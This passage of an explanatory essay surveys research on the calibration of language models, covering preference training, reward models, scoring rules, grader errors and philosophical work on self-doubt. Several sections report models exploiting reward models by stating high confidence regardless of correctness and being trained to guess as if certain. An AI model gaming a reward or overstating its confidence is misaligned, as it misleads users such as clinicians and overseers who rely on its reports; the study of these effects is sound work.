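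A modest number of labels would expose that drop. If the hospital checks 100 randomly chosen answers from the clinic against a reliable source, it should find about 63 of them right, with a standard error of about 5, which is hard to reconcile with 90%. Garg and colleagues object that fresh labels are often too expensive and slow to collect, especially where the questions keep changing. But the number of labels needed to check overall accuracy does not grow with the number of questions the model answers. The checked answers must be a random sample of all the model's answers, including those in which it is confident.

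## How preference training changes confidence

To make a chat model, developers first train a base model to predict text. They usually then apply instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, followed by training with rewards. In preference training, the rewards come from people's judgments or from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict those judgments. The model's confidence tends to match its accuracy after it is trained to predict text, and to exceed it after training with rewards.

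### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A base model learns by lowering its prediction loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model is calibrated when there is no easy way left to lower this loss.

Suppose that on many questions a model gives 70% of its probability to its favourite answer, but the text contains that answer only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the split between the favourite and everything else is

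−.6 ln .7 − .4 ln .3 = .696.

If the model moved the favourite down to 60%, this would fall to

−.6 ln .6 − .4 ln .4 = .673.

The model can make this gain by applying a rule such as "where confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%", without identifying which of its answers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind would lower its loss.

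They then assume that training on text does not leave easy improvements unused, which they have only partly proved. An improvement is easy if the model can apply it while writing one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. It must therefore be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, but it does not have to know which answer is correct.

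The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict calibration after training by reward, which no longer minimises prediction loss, or when a model reasons at length and cannot predict beforehand what answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, using models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters and questions on mathematics, trivia and obscure facts. They measured confidence by how often a model's 50 answers to each question agreed, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

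Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, regardless of size. Models with further training were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on for each of several models to predict the model's own answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way were well calibrated, as the theory requires.

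The same theory explains why image classifiers are less reliably calibrated than base models. Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise, but they often keep training a classifier as long as its error rate is falling, even if its loss is rising.

In this theory, however, the right answer is whatever the text contains. If every text gives the misprinted dose, a model that puts 97% on "50 mg" has a loss of .03 each time the dose appears, while a model that puts 5% on it has a loss of 3.0. Training on text therefore pushes confidence in the misprint towards 100%, and a model that reached 100% would be perfectly calibrated to its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly do not expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people often write.

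Calibration does not prevent ordinary errors either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Where possible falsehoods far outnumber truths, they find that, approximately,

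share of false statements ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and is small after training on text. A calibrated base model must therefore make false statements about matters on which it cannot tell truth from falsehood. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, for example, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

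An overseer has some chance of noticing these errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From prediction to reward

Later training can remove many such falsehoods, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observed that it also makes the model less calibrated. The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, expected calibration error rose from .007 in the base model to .074 after further training. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, which suggests the model's confidence had changed far more than its knowledge.

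Developers of newer models have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from small open models.

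Training by reward has a different optimum from training on text. Suppose a reward model scores the answer "50 mg" at 1.0 and "5 mg" at .9. A model that gives the first answer with probability s and otherwise the second earns

1.0 × s + .9 × (1 − s) = .9 + .1s

on average, which is largest when s is 1. A small difference in reward can thus be enough to move all the probability to one answer, whereas prediction loss would keep both answers in proportion to their frequency in the text. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens this effect without reversing it.

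In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference collapse" for a model's tendency, after preference training, to favour the more popular answer more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the trained model often favours it by more than 70 to 30. This tendency extends to comparisons that were not in the training data and to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

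The raters' own mistakes enter through the reward model. For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss is

−ln σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where R is the score it gives. If 95% of raters prefer "50 mg" to "5 mg", the loss is smallest when σ of the difference equals .95, so the reward model should score the wrong dose higher by ln 19, or about 2.9. The calculation would be the same if the raters were right.

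Raters can also correct errors that a model learned from text. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after preference training. OpenAI did not check whether the training data overlapped with the test, so part of the gain may come from overlap. It is still plausible that raters mark down popular misconceptions they recognise. When raters share an error with the text, however, preference training tends to strengthen it.

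Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. However, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning alone made several open models overconfident on MMLU, so preference training is not the only source of overconfidence.

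The two studies measured different things, since Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of exam options and Nakkiran and colleagues used repeated open-ended answers. Their theories are compatible, because instruction tuning minimises a prediction loss on its own examples, and Huang and colleagues treat the exam questions as lying outside those examples. Huang and colleagues' remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model towards a target that leaves a little probability for every possible token. This reduced calibration error with hardly any loss of accuracy, though it helped the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less than the eight-billion-parameter version.

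### Reward models that favour high confidence

Preference training also affects the confidence that a model states in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after preference training by asking them to rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The ratings varied before the training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. This happened both in a model trained with a separate reward model and in one trained directly on pairs of answers.

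To find the cause, Leng and colleagues used a test set that pairs each prompt with a good answer and a bad one. They added an instruction explaining the confidence scale and attached a random score to each answer, 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently ranked the high-confidence copy higher, even if the answer was bad. When the good answer had the low score and the bad answer the high one, the models ranked the bad answer higher much more often than when neither had a score.

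A model can exploit this preference by adding a high score to everything it writes. Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on the answers that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training uses its scores:

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − .5).

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without any stated confidence, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. The model therefore gets more reward by stating high confidence in answers that score above m and low confidence in those that score below it.

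In tests on six datasets, both corrections lowered calibration error compared with standard preference training, with similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics, retraining the reward model cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points. But the formula is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model does best by stating 0 when it expects a below-average score and 1 when it expects an above-average score. The formula is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

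Neither correction requires a set of correct answers in addition to the preference data, so both are easy to apply. Without those answers, however, they tie confidence to raters' preferences and reward models' scores. If a reward model gives the misprinted dose an above-average score, the formula gives the model a higher reward for stating that dose with more confidence.

### Stated confidence compared with token confidence

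Since preference training distorts token probabilities, an overseer might do better by asking the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration*, using the versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude available at the time. On trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, verbalized confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often halving the expected calibration error.

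This does not conflict with Leng and colleagues' finding that preference training inflates verbalized confidence. Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with token confidence after training, while Leng and colleagues compared verbalized confidence before and after training. Training can make both measures worse, but token confidence more so.

Later work suggests that the advantage is less general than it seemed. As described earlier, Kim and Kang found that verbalized confidence ranked answers better or worse than token confidence depending on the text that came before the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a case in which only token confidence helped in choosing which answers to check. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to questions that require combining facts from several passages. Afterwards,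 the calibration errors were similar, at .37 for verbalized confidence and .36 for token confidence, but verbalized confidence had an AUROC of .50, which is chance level, while token confidence had one of .72. The rewards came from an answer key instead of people's preferences, so the result is about a related kind of training.

Verbalized confidence can also be poorly calibrated in more recent commercial models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on rating texts as human annotators would. For the humour of edited headlines, the calibration error was .329 for GPT-5-mini and .270 for GPT-5-nano. For the sense of control that a text conveys, the errors were .624 and .446.

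Recalibration on labelled examples with methods such as isotonic regression reduced these errors to about .03 or less. On the headlines, however, GPT-5-mini's Brier score was still .235, only slightly better than the .25 from always stating 50%. Its recalibrated confidence was therefore only weakly related to whether its ratings were right.

### When calibration can be restored

Xiao and colleagues ask whether a model has to give up accuracy to regain calibration. They define A* as the highest accuracy that a model of a given kind can reach with no calibration error. A model with accuracy A below A* can have a calibration error anywhere from 0 to 2(A* − A), so it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model with accuracy above A* must have some calibration error. If A* is 60%, for instance, a model that is right 70% of the time cannot be perfectly calibrated.

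Nobody knows the value of A* for a real model, so a developer can't use the theory to determine in advance which case applies. Xiao and colleagues infer from their experiments that preference-trained models are usually below A*. They further trained four such models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The table gives the expected calibration error on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions from outside the training data.

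| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature scaling | Further training | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | .195 | .113 | .024 | .121 | .068 | .069 |
| Vicuna-7B | .142 | .060 | .038 | .085 | .022 | .033 |
| Olmo2-7B | .156 | .067 | .054 | .133 | .116 | .023 |
| Mistral-7B | .201 | .080 | .065 | .132 | .099 | .042 |

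Further training reduced calibration error in every case and slightly raised accuracy. It always reduced the error more than temperature scaling did on questions from the same sources as the training data, but on ARC-Challenge it did so for only two of the four models. The training had little effect on which answers were preferred in comparisons where another model stood in for human raters.

A more intensive version, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised the Llama model's accuracy on the same sources from 62% to 83%. Its calibration error was .090, compared with .024 for the gentler version. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had passed A*. All these experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the method works for free-form answers.

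The method works because the model learns from the answer key where its preferred option is wrong. However, *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a correction that leaves the model itself unchanged, cautions that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still incorrect.

### Rewards for guessing and rewards for calibration

Some overconfidence comes from the way developers grade answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to give guesses as if they knew the answer.

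Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few special tests for false statements would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is positive only if

p > k/(1 + k).

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a smaller change, reporting a calibration score next to every benchmark result.

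Developers can also put calibration into the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its real probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

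Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence p is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong, so a model could gain by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that rules with a suitable bound on their scores avoid the problem.

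The training questions came from HotpotQA, which provides passages to read with each question. Two thirds of the questions had some or all of the relevant passages removed. Accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone, while calibration error was .03 with the new reward and .37 with the correctness-only reward. On six other datasets, the average calibration error was .21 with the new reward, .46 with the correctness-only reward, and .40 for the base model. The AUROC on these datasets was .68 with the new reward and at chance level with the correctness-only reward.

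The new reward also helped on unfamiliar questions, but the calibration error there was seven times as large as on familiar ones. The training questions also suited the method, because when a relevant passage is missing, the model can detect that it lacks evidence and learn to lower its confidence, whereas a misprint provides no such sign.

A follow-up, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), found that a model trained with this reward often states different levels of confidence for answers with the same meaning. Yu, Niu and colleagues therefore based part of the reward on agreement among repeated answers instead of a stated number. The model answers each question eight times. On top of the usual reward for correctness, a correct answer earns the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree.

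Without this addition, a wrong answer scores zero whether or not the model repeats it, so a model can settle on one wrong answer and look as confident as when it is right. The addition would not work alone, because eight different wrong answers would all earn the full point. Yu and colleagues therefore give it less weight early in training, when correct answers are rare, and more later.

The table gives the calibration error of three models trained on HotpotQA, both on HotpotQA and averaged over three other sets of questions. Rewarding Doubt is another method that rewards accurate statements of confidence.

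| Reward in training | Llama: HotpotQA | Llama: others | Qwen: HotpotQA | Qwen: others | Mistral: HotpotQA | Mistral: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | .295 | .132 | .305 | .244 | .256 | .182 |
| Correctness only | .257 | .162 | .301 | .243 | .253 | .190 |
| Rewarding Doubt | .176 | .204 | .161 | .109 | .099 | .145 |
| Damani and colleagues | .176 | .159 | .237 | .187 | .212 | .174 |
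| Yu and colleagues | .098 | .111 | .115 | .109 | .097 | .141 |

The reward for agreement gave the lowest error, or tied for it, in every column. The older methods did not always transfer to the unfamiliar sets. Llama's error on these sets was larger after training with the reward of Damani and colleagues than before any training. Rewarding Doubt did well with Mistral, but accuracy on one of the unfamiliar sets fell from 42% to 19%. The comparison is not entirely even, because the rows for these two methods use the confidence the model stated, while the other rows use the agreement among answers.

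### When the grader is wrong

All these rewards depend on an answer key, a human rater or another model to determine which answers are correct, and all three can be wrong. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that models used as graders sometimes accept long answers that are incorrect.

Let z be 1 if the grader approves an answer and 0 if not, and let a be the probability of approval. The reward of Damani and colleagues becomes z − (q − z)², and its expected value is

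a − (q − a)² − a(1 − a) = a² − (q − a)².

This is largest when q equals a, so the best confidence to state is the probability that the grader approves. The formula does not include whether the answer is true.

Suppose the grader accepts the false answer "50 mg" 95% of the time. The model's expected reward depends on its stated confidence as follows.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
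| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | .093 |
| 50% | .700 |
| 95% | .903 |
| 100% | .900 |

A model that stated 0%, the true probability that its answer is correct, would receive no reward. Training pushes its stated confidence towards 95%, and if the same grader then tests its calibration, the model will appear perfectly calibrated. The reward also affects which answer the model gives. If the grader approves the correct answer, "5 mg", only 10% of the time, the model can receive a reward of at most 0.1² = 0.01 for giving it.

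This calculation gives the best response to the reward, and training only approximates that response. With an error of .21 on unfamiliar questions, a model may well state a confidence other than 95%, but the reward does not push that deviation toward the truth.

Some grading errors are less harmful. Suppose a grader approves correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, whatever the question. An answer that has a probability p of being correct then gets approval with probability

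a = tp + f(1 − p), so that p = (a − f)/(t − f).

An overseer who knows t and f can use the second formula to convert the model's stated confidence back into a probability of being correct. If t is .98 and f is .05, a stated confidence of 51.5% corresponds to a 50% probability of being correct.

The conversion fails if the error rates depend on the kind of question. Suppose the grader wrongly approves 95% of false answers about the misprinted drugs but only 5% of other false answers, and 4% of all false answers concern those drugs. Its overall rate of wrong approvals is then

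.04 × .95 + .96 × .05 = .086.

An overseer who audits the grader on a mixture of questions would find this figure, and might also find that it approves 98% of correct answers. For the answer "50 mg", with a stated confidence of 95%, the conversion gives

(.95 − .086)/(.98 − .086) = .97.

The correction raises the confidence in a false answer from 95% to 97%. The formula would give 0 if f were set to .95, the grader's actual error rate for these drugs, but the overseer needs a source with the right doses to measure that rate.

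## Whether a reasoner can doubt its own systematic error

A careful pharmacist who knows that handbooks contain misprints might hesitate over a dose of 50 mg, and a model could in principle do the same. An argument about two possible worlds shows a limit on how useful such hesitation can be for any trained system. Statisticians and philosophers have found further limits for coherent reasoners, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory.

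### The two-worlds argument

In world A, a drug's safe daily dose is 5 mg, but it is misprinted as 50 mg in every text. In world B, the safe dose really is 50 mg. The texts contain no other evidence about the dose.

1. The training data are the same in both worlds.
2. The same data and the same training procedure produce the same model.
3. Asked the same question, the same model gives the same answer with the same confidence.
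4. The answer is wrong in A and right in B.
5. Therefore the model's confidence cannot be low where the answer is wrong and high where it is right.

If the model states confidence c in "50 mg", its Brier penalty is c² in world A and (1 − c)² in world B, so any change in c that lowers the penalty in one world raises it in the other. The penalties in A and B are .94 and .0009 at 97% confidence, .25 and .25 at 50%, and .0009 and .94 at 3%.

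The same holds for calibration on a whole family of drugs. Suppose the model gets 18% of the doses right in world A and 93% in world B. Its average confidence is the same in both, so the two gaps between confidence and accuracy add up to at least 75 points, and at least one of them is 37.5 points or more. If its average confidence is 90%, it is 72 points overconfident in A and 3 points underconfident in B.

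The argument holds however an overseer obtains the confidence, because verbalized confidence, token confidence, sample agreement and any reading of the model's internal states depend only on the model and the question, which are the same in both worlds. Garg and colleagues' proof about estimating accuracy without labels, described earlier, relies on a similar pair of cases.

### Where the premises can fail

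Two training runs on the same data rarely produce exactly the same model, because training starts from random weights and takes the texts in random order. This barely affects the argument, because the random numbers are unrelated to the drug. Any given model is therefore as likely to result in A as in B, and average confidence is the same in both.

The premise that the model receives the same question in both worlds is weaker, because many current systems search the web or read a patient's chart before they answer. If the chart in world A lists 5 mg tablets, the model receives different inputs in the two worlds and can respond differently. But a search doesn't help distinguish the worlds if it only returns more copies of the misprint.

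"Training data" must also include everything that shapes the model, including raters' judgments and answer keys. If a pharmacist rating answers in world A marks down "50 mg", the data differ between the worlds and the argument no longer applies.

The most doubtful premise is that nothing else in the data bears on the dose. A real drug leaves many traces. Manufacturers sell it in tablets of a suitable strength, doctors publish reports of overdoses, and related drugs often have related doses. Suppose a reasoner gives 50 mg a probability of 97% because of the handbooks, which is odds of about 32 to 1. It then comes across texts about 5 mg tablets, which it considers 50 times as likely if the true dose is 5 mg. The odds become

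32.3 / 50 = .65 to 1,

and the probability of 50 mg drops to 39%. A reasoner could therefore come to doubt the misprint without ever reading a correct statement of the dose.

A real model may fail to put such traces together, but that is a failure of inference, which better training might fix. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" could be an example, because a model trained on text about electron microscopy has plenty of evidence that the phrase makes no sense. Someone's date of birth is connected to fewer other facts, so the two-worlds argument applies to it more closely.

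One can always imagine two worlds with the same data, for instance by supposing that the texts about tablets are wrong too. The other evidence affects how probable each world is, and therefore how much confidence is reasonable.

### A coherent reasoner expects to be calibrated

An overseer might hope to get around the problem by asking the model how often it is wrong when it is 97% sure. A coherent reasoner can only answer "3% of the time". Take n claims A₁ to Aₙ, each with probability p, and let Iᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. The expected share of true claims is

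E[(I₁ + … + Iₙ)/n] = (P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ))/n = p.

The derivation uses only the rule that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so it holds even if the claims are related and p is an unreasonable probability. A coherent reasoner that is 97% sure of each of 1,000 doses must expect 970 to be right, even if all the handbooks are wrong. Its answer to the overseer only restates its confidence and gives no evidence that the confidence is justified.

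However, the identity fixes only the average number of right answers. If the reasoner regards the 1,000 answers as independent, it expects between about 960 and 980 to be right. If it thinks they all come from one handbook that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it sees a 97% chance that all 1,000 are right and a 3% chance that none are. The average is 970 in both cases. A coherent reasoner can therefore take the possibility of systematic error seriously, but it cannot expect more errors on average than its confidence implies.

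In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider someone who assigns probabilities to events they regard as interchangeable, without learning how earlier ones turned out. They show that this person should expect to be well calibrated if and only if they regard the events as independent. A model that answers nurses' questions all day and never learns which answers were right is in a similar position.

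For forecasters who do learn the outcomes, Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved something much stronger than the identity. A forecaster states the probability of rain each day, knowing whether it rained on all the days before. Someone then picks out test days by any rule that decides whether to include a day using only what the forecaster knew the day before. Let fₖ be the average forecast for the selected days up to day k, and pₖ the share of them on which it rained. If the selection goes on forever, a coherent forecaster must be certain, with probability 1, that

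pₖ − fₖ → 0.

The proof works with the difference between each day's outcome (1 or 0) and its forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, that difference has an expected value of zero, given everything known the day before. Dawid divides the difference on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. The running total has no tendency to drift, and its expected square never exceeds

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ .41,

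because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ¼. A total with these properties settles at a finite value with probability 1, and it can do so only if the average difference goes to zero. The rule for picking days must not use the outcome itself, since anyone could otherwise select only the dry days.

The theorem covers every group of days that the forecaster can recognise beforehand, such as Tuesdays or days after rain. So a coherent forecaster with feedback is sure that it will be multicalibrated in the long run.

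Dawid found this certainty disturbing. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's highest temperature in Denver, and over many days 80% of the temperatures exceed their medians. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's temperature, including the next day's, still has a 50% chance of exceeding its median, independently of the others. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster must dismiss the possibility of miscalibration, whatever the record shows.

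In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane objected that a coherent forecaster has already planned how to respond to every possible record, so no record gives them a reason to change the plan. For example, a sensible forecaster would have planned to raise the median after a run of hot days. But Kadane also pointed out that nobody could list in advance everything they might learn, and without such a plan a bad record is a real warning.

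Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as they would an external forecasting system, using them tentatively and recalibrating or replacing them when they fail. He admitted that this is incoherent. He doubted that any coherent set of probabilities could correct itself in this way, and Oakes (1985) showed that none can.

The dilemma is less serious for AI systems. Dawid noted that it would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never thought it infallible and can modify it when its predictions go wrong. A hospital can recalibrate its model without being incoherent itself. However, it needs to know the outcomes to do this, and it has none for the misprinted drug until somebody checks.

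### Believing oneself an anti-expert

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, asked how bad a reasoner can rationally believe its own opinions are. They distinguish evidence that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it tracks the truth poorly, from evidence that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. Someone whose opinions on a subject are anti-reliable is an anti-expert on it.

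*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) describes a result by Egan and Elga. They assume that a rational reasoner is coherent, and that it is certain and reasonably accurate about what its own probabilities are. Using the Brier score to measure the accuracy of the reasoner's opinions, they show that it can consider itself an anti-expert only to a very limited degree.

A reasoner that assigns a claim probability p, and knows that it does, expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), as given earlier. This is never more than .25, which is the penalty for stating 50%, so the reasoner can't expect to do worse than someone who states 50% for everything. A reasoner that is 97% confident in the misprinted dose expects a penalty of .029, but its actual penalty in world A is .94.

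The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If a reasoner knows it answered "50 mg", it must treat "my answer is wrong" and "the dose is not 50 mg" as the same claim. If it is 97% sure that the dose is 50 mg, it can give that claim a probability of only 3%.

It is easy to believe that someone else is an anti-expert. Christensen retells Egan and Elga's story of Professor X, who studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z is an anti-expert in geology. X then discovers that she is Z herself. Egan and Elga hold that X should now change her views on geology until she is no longer an anti-expert. On their view, she may believe that she was one, but not that she still is.

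Sherrilyn Roush finds this unsatisfying in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If X applies the bad record only to her past self, she has no reason to revise anything now, but if she applies it to her present self, she is incoherent. Bommarito argues in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (2010) that some real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

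Christensen argues that a rational reasoner need not be certain of its own probabilities. People can be mistaken about how sure they are, so even a perfectly rational person should allow for being mistaken. Coherence and perfect self-knowledge together imply that a person's probability for A, given that their probability for A is n, should be n. Christensen gives a case where this principle fails without that self-knowledge. Suppose psychologists report that most people give a probability of about .0001 to being the Messiah. Someone who supposes that they share this tendency should still put the chance that they are the Messiah below one in a million.

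A weaker constraint survives. Suppose Christensen is 90% sure of having an 80% confidence in sunshine tomorrow, but thinks that, given such confidence, the chance of sunshine is only 60%. Coherence then requires a probability of sunshine between

.9 × .6 + .1 × 0 = .54 and .9 × .6 + .1 × 1 = .64,

so 80% is too high. A reasoner that knows its own confidence fairly well and distrusts it has to lower it.

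Language models may know their own confidence much less well, since Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of .135 between stated ratings and answer probabilities. A model could therefore state 97% confidence in a dose and also state that its answers on doses are usually wrong. The philosophical results do not rule this out, because the model doesn't meet their assumptions.

### Growing certain of something false

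A Bayesian reasoner starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and raises or lowers them according to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. It can only move probability among the hypotheses it started with. If all of them are false, one will usually still predict the evidence better than the rest, and the reasoner can become nearly certain of that one.

Suppose a reasoner starts out thinking that 5 mg and 50 mg are equally likely to be the right dose. It assumes that each text independently gives the right dose with probability .9 and the wrong one with probability .1. Each text that gives 50 mg therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that dose by nine. In fact, all the texts copy a single misprinted source, and the reasoner has no hypothesis in which texts copy one another.

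The table compares this reasoner with another that starts with a 1% probability that all the texts copy one source, which is right with probability .9.

| Texts read, all giving 50 mg | Probability of 5 mg, no copying considered | Probability of 5 mg, copying considered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .10 |
| 2 | .012 | .013 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | .003 |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | .019 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | .10 |

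The reasoner's doubt returns in the last column because a hundred independent texts would almost certainly include some errors. Perfect agreement is therefore a sign of copying, and a hundred copies provide no more evidence than one source. The reasoner comes to suspect the texts without having read anything about misprints.

But its doubt levels off at .10, the error rate of a single source, however many more copies it reads. It has learned that the texts are copies but not whether the original was right, because they are copies in both worlds. Training does little to teach a language model even that the texts are copies, because it rewards predicting text, and the next text will give 50 mg whether the others are independent or copied.

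A false set of hypotheses can also pass a test of calibration. Dawid describes a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the day before. After r rainy days out of n, this forecaster states a probability of

(r + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days that follow a rainy one. After 10,000 days, a forecaster who assumes the same chance of rain every day will be almost certain that this chance is within about a percentage point of 50%. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, but those for days after rain are 30 points too low, which only someone who looks at those days separately will see.

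Including the truth among the hypotheses does not always help. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) recounts a result by the statistician David Freedman about chance processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. A reasoner can initially give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis, however small, and still become increasingly certain of a false one as typical data come in.

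Belot argues that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance, or "orgulity". In his example, a reasoner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic. Any finite beginning is compatible with either answer. Belot calls the reasoner open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some continuation would bring its probability for "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. An adversary can then alternate between such continuations forever, so that the reasoner never settles on an answer.

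Belot proves that the sequences on which an open-minded reasoner fails are typical, in the topological sense that the exceptions are negligible. Yet the reasoner must give probability 0 to the set of all these sequences. Belot regards this as a defect in the theory, since anyone who understood the problem would allow some chance of failure.

Elga (2016) replied in *Bayesian humility* that the certainty depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians accept this rule only for finite lists and can give failure as much probability as they like. Gong and colleagues answered that the modest probabilities Elga proposed support deceptive probabilities, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

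Others have limited Belot's conclusion without changing the rules of probability. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears when we consider a large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* shows that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem, though not for all.

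The dispute matters less for the misprinted dose than it may seem to. Belot contrasts the puzzle with a case in which someone hears only the results of coin tosses and must work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but provide no evidence about the denomination, so a Bayesian can remain unsure of it forever. Worlds A and B are like the nickel and the dime. Coherence doesn't require a reasoner to be certain that it lives in B. A reasoner that is certain of this either started out certain or, like the one in the table, left out the copying hypothesis.

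### Evidence about one's own reliability

People often find good reason to doubt themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who has diagnosed an embolism and then realises she has not slept for 36 hours. Another is a pilot who calculates that the plane has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then sees that it is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair judgment without the pilot noticing. Neither has learned anything new about the patient or the fuel, but both should be less confident.

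Roush shows how to describe this coherently. Let q be a claim, x the reasoner's confidence in it, and y the objective probability that q is true when the reasoner has confidence x. Then

P(q | confidence in q is x, and objective probability of q at that confidence is y) = y.

A reasoner that believes the answers it gives with 97% confidence are right only 75% of the time should lower its confidence in them to 75%. It can notice this mismatch without being incoherent, because its own probability and the objective probability are different quantities. According to Roush, this approach also avoids Dawid's conclusion that a coherent forecaster must ignore a bad record.

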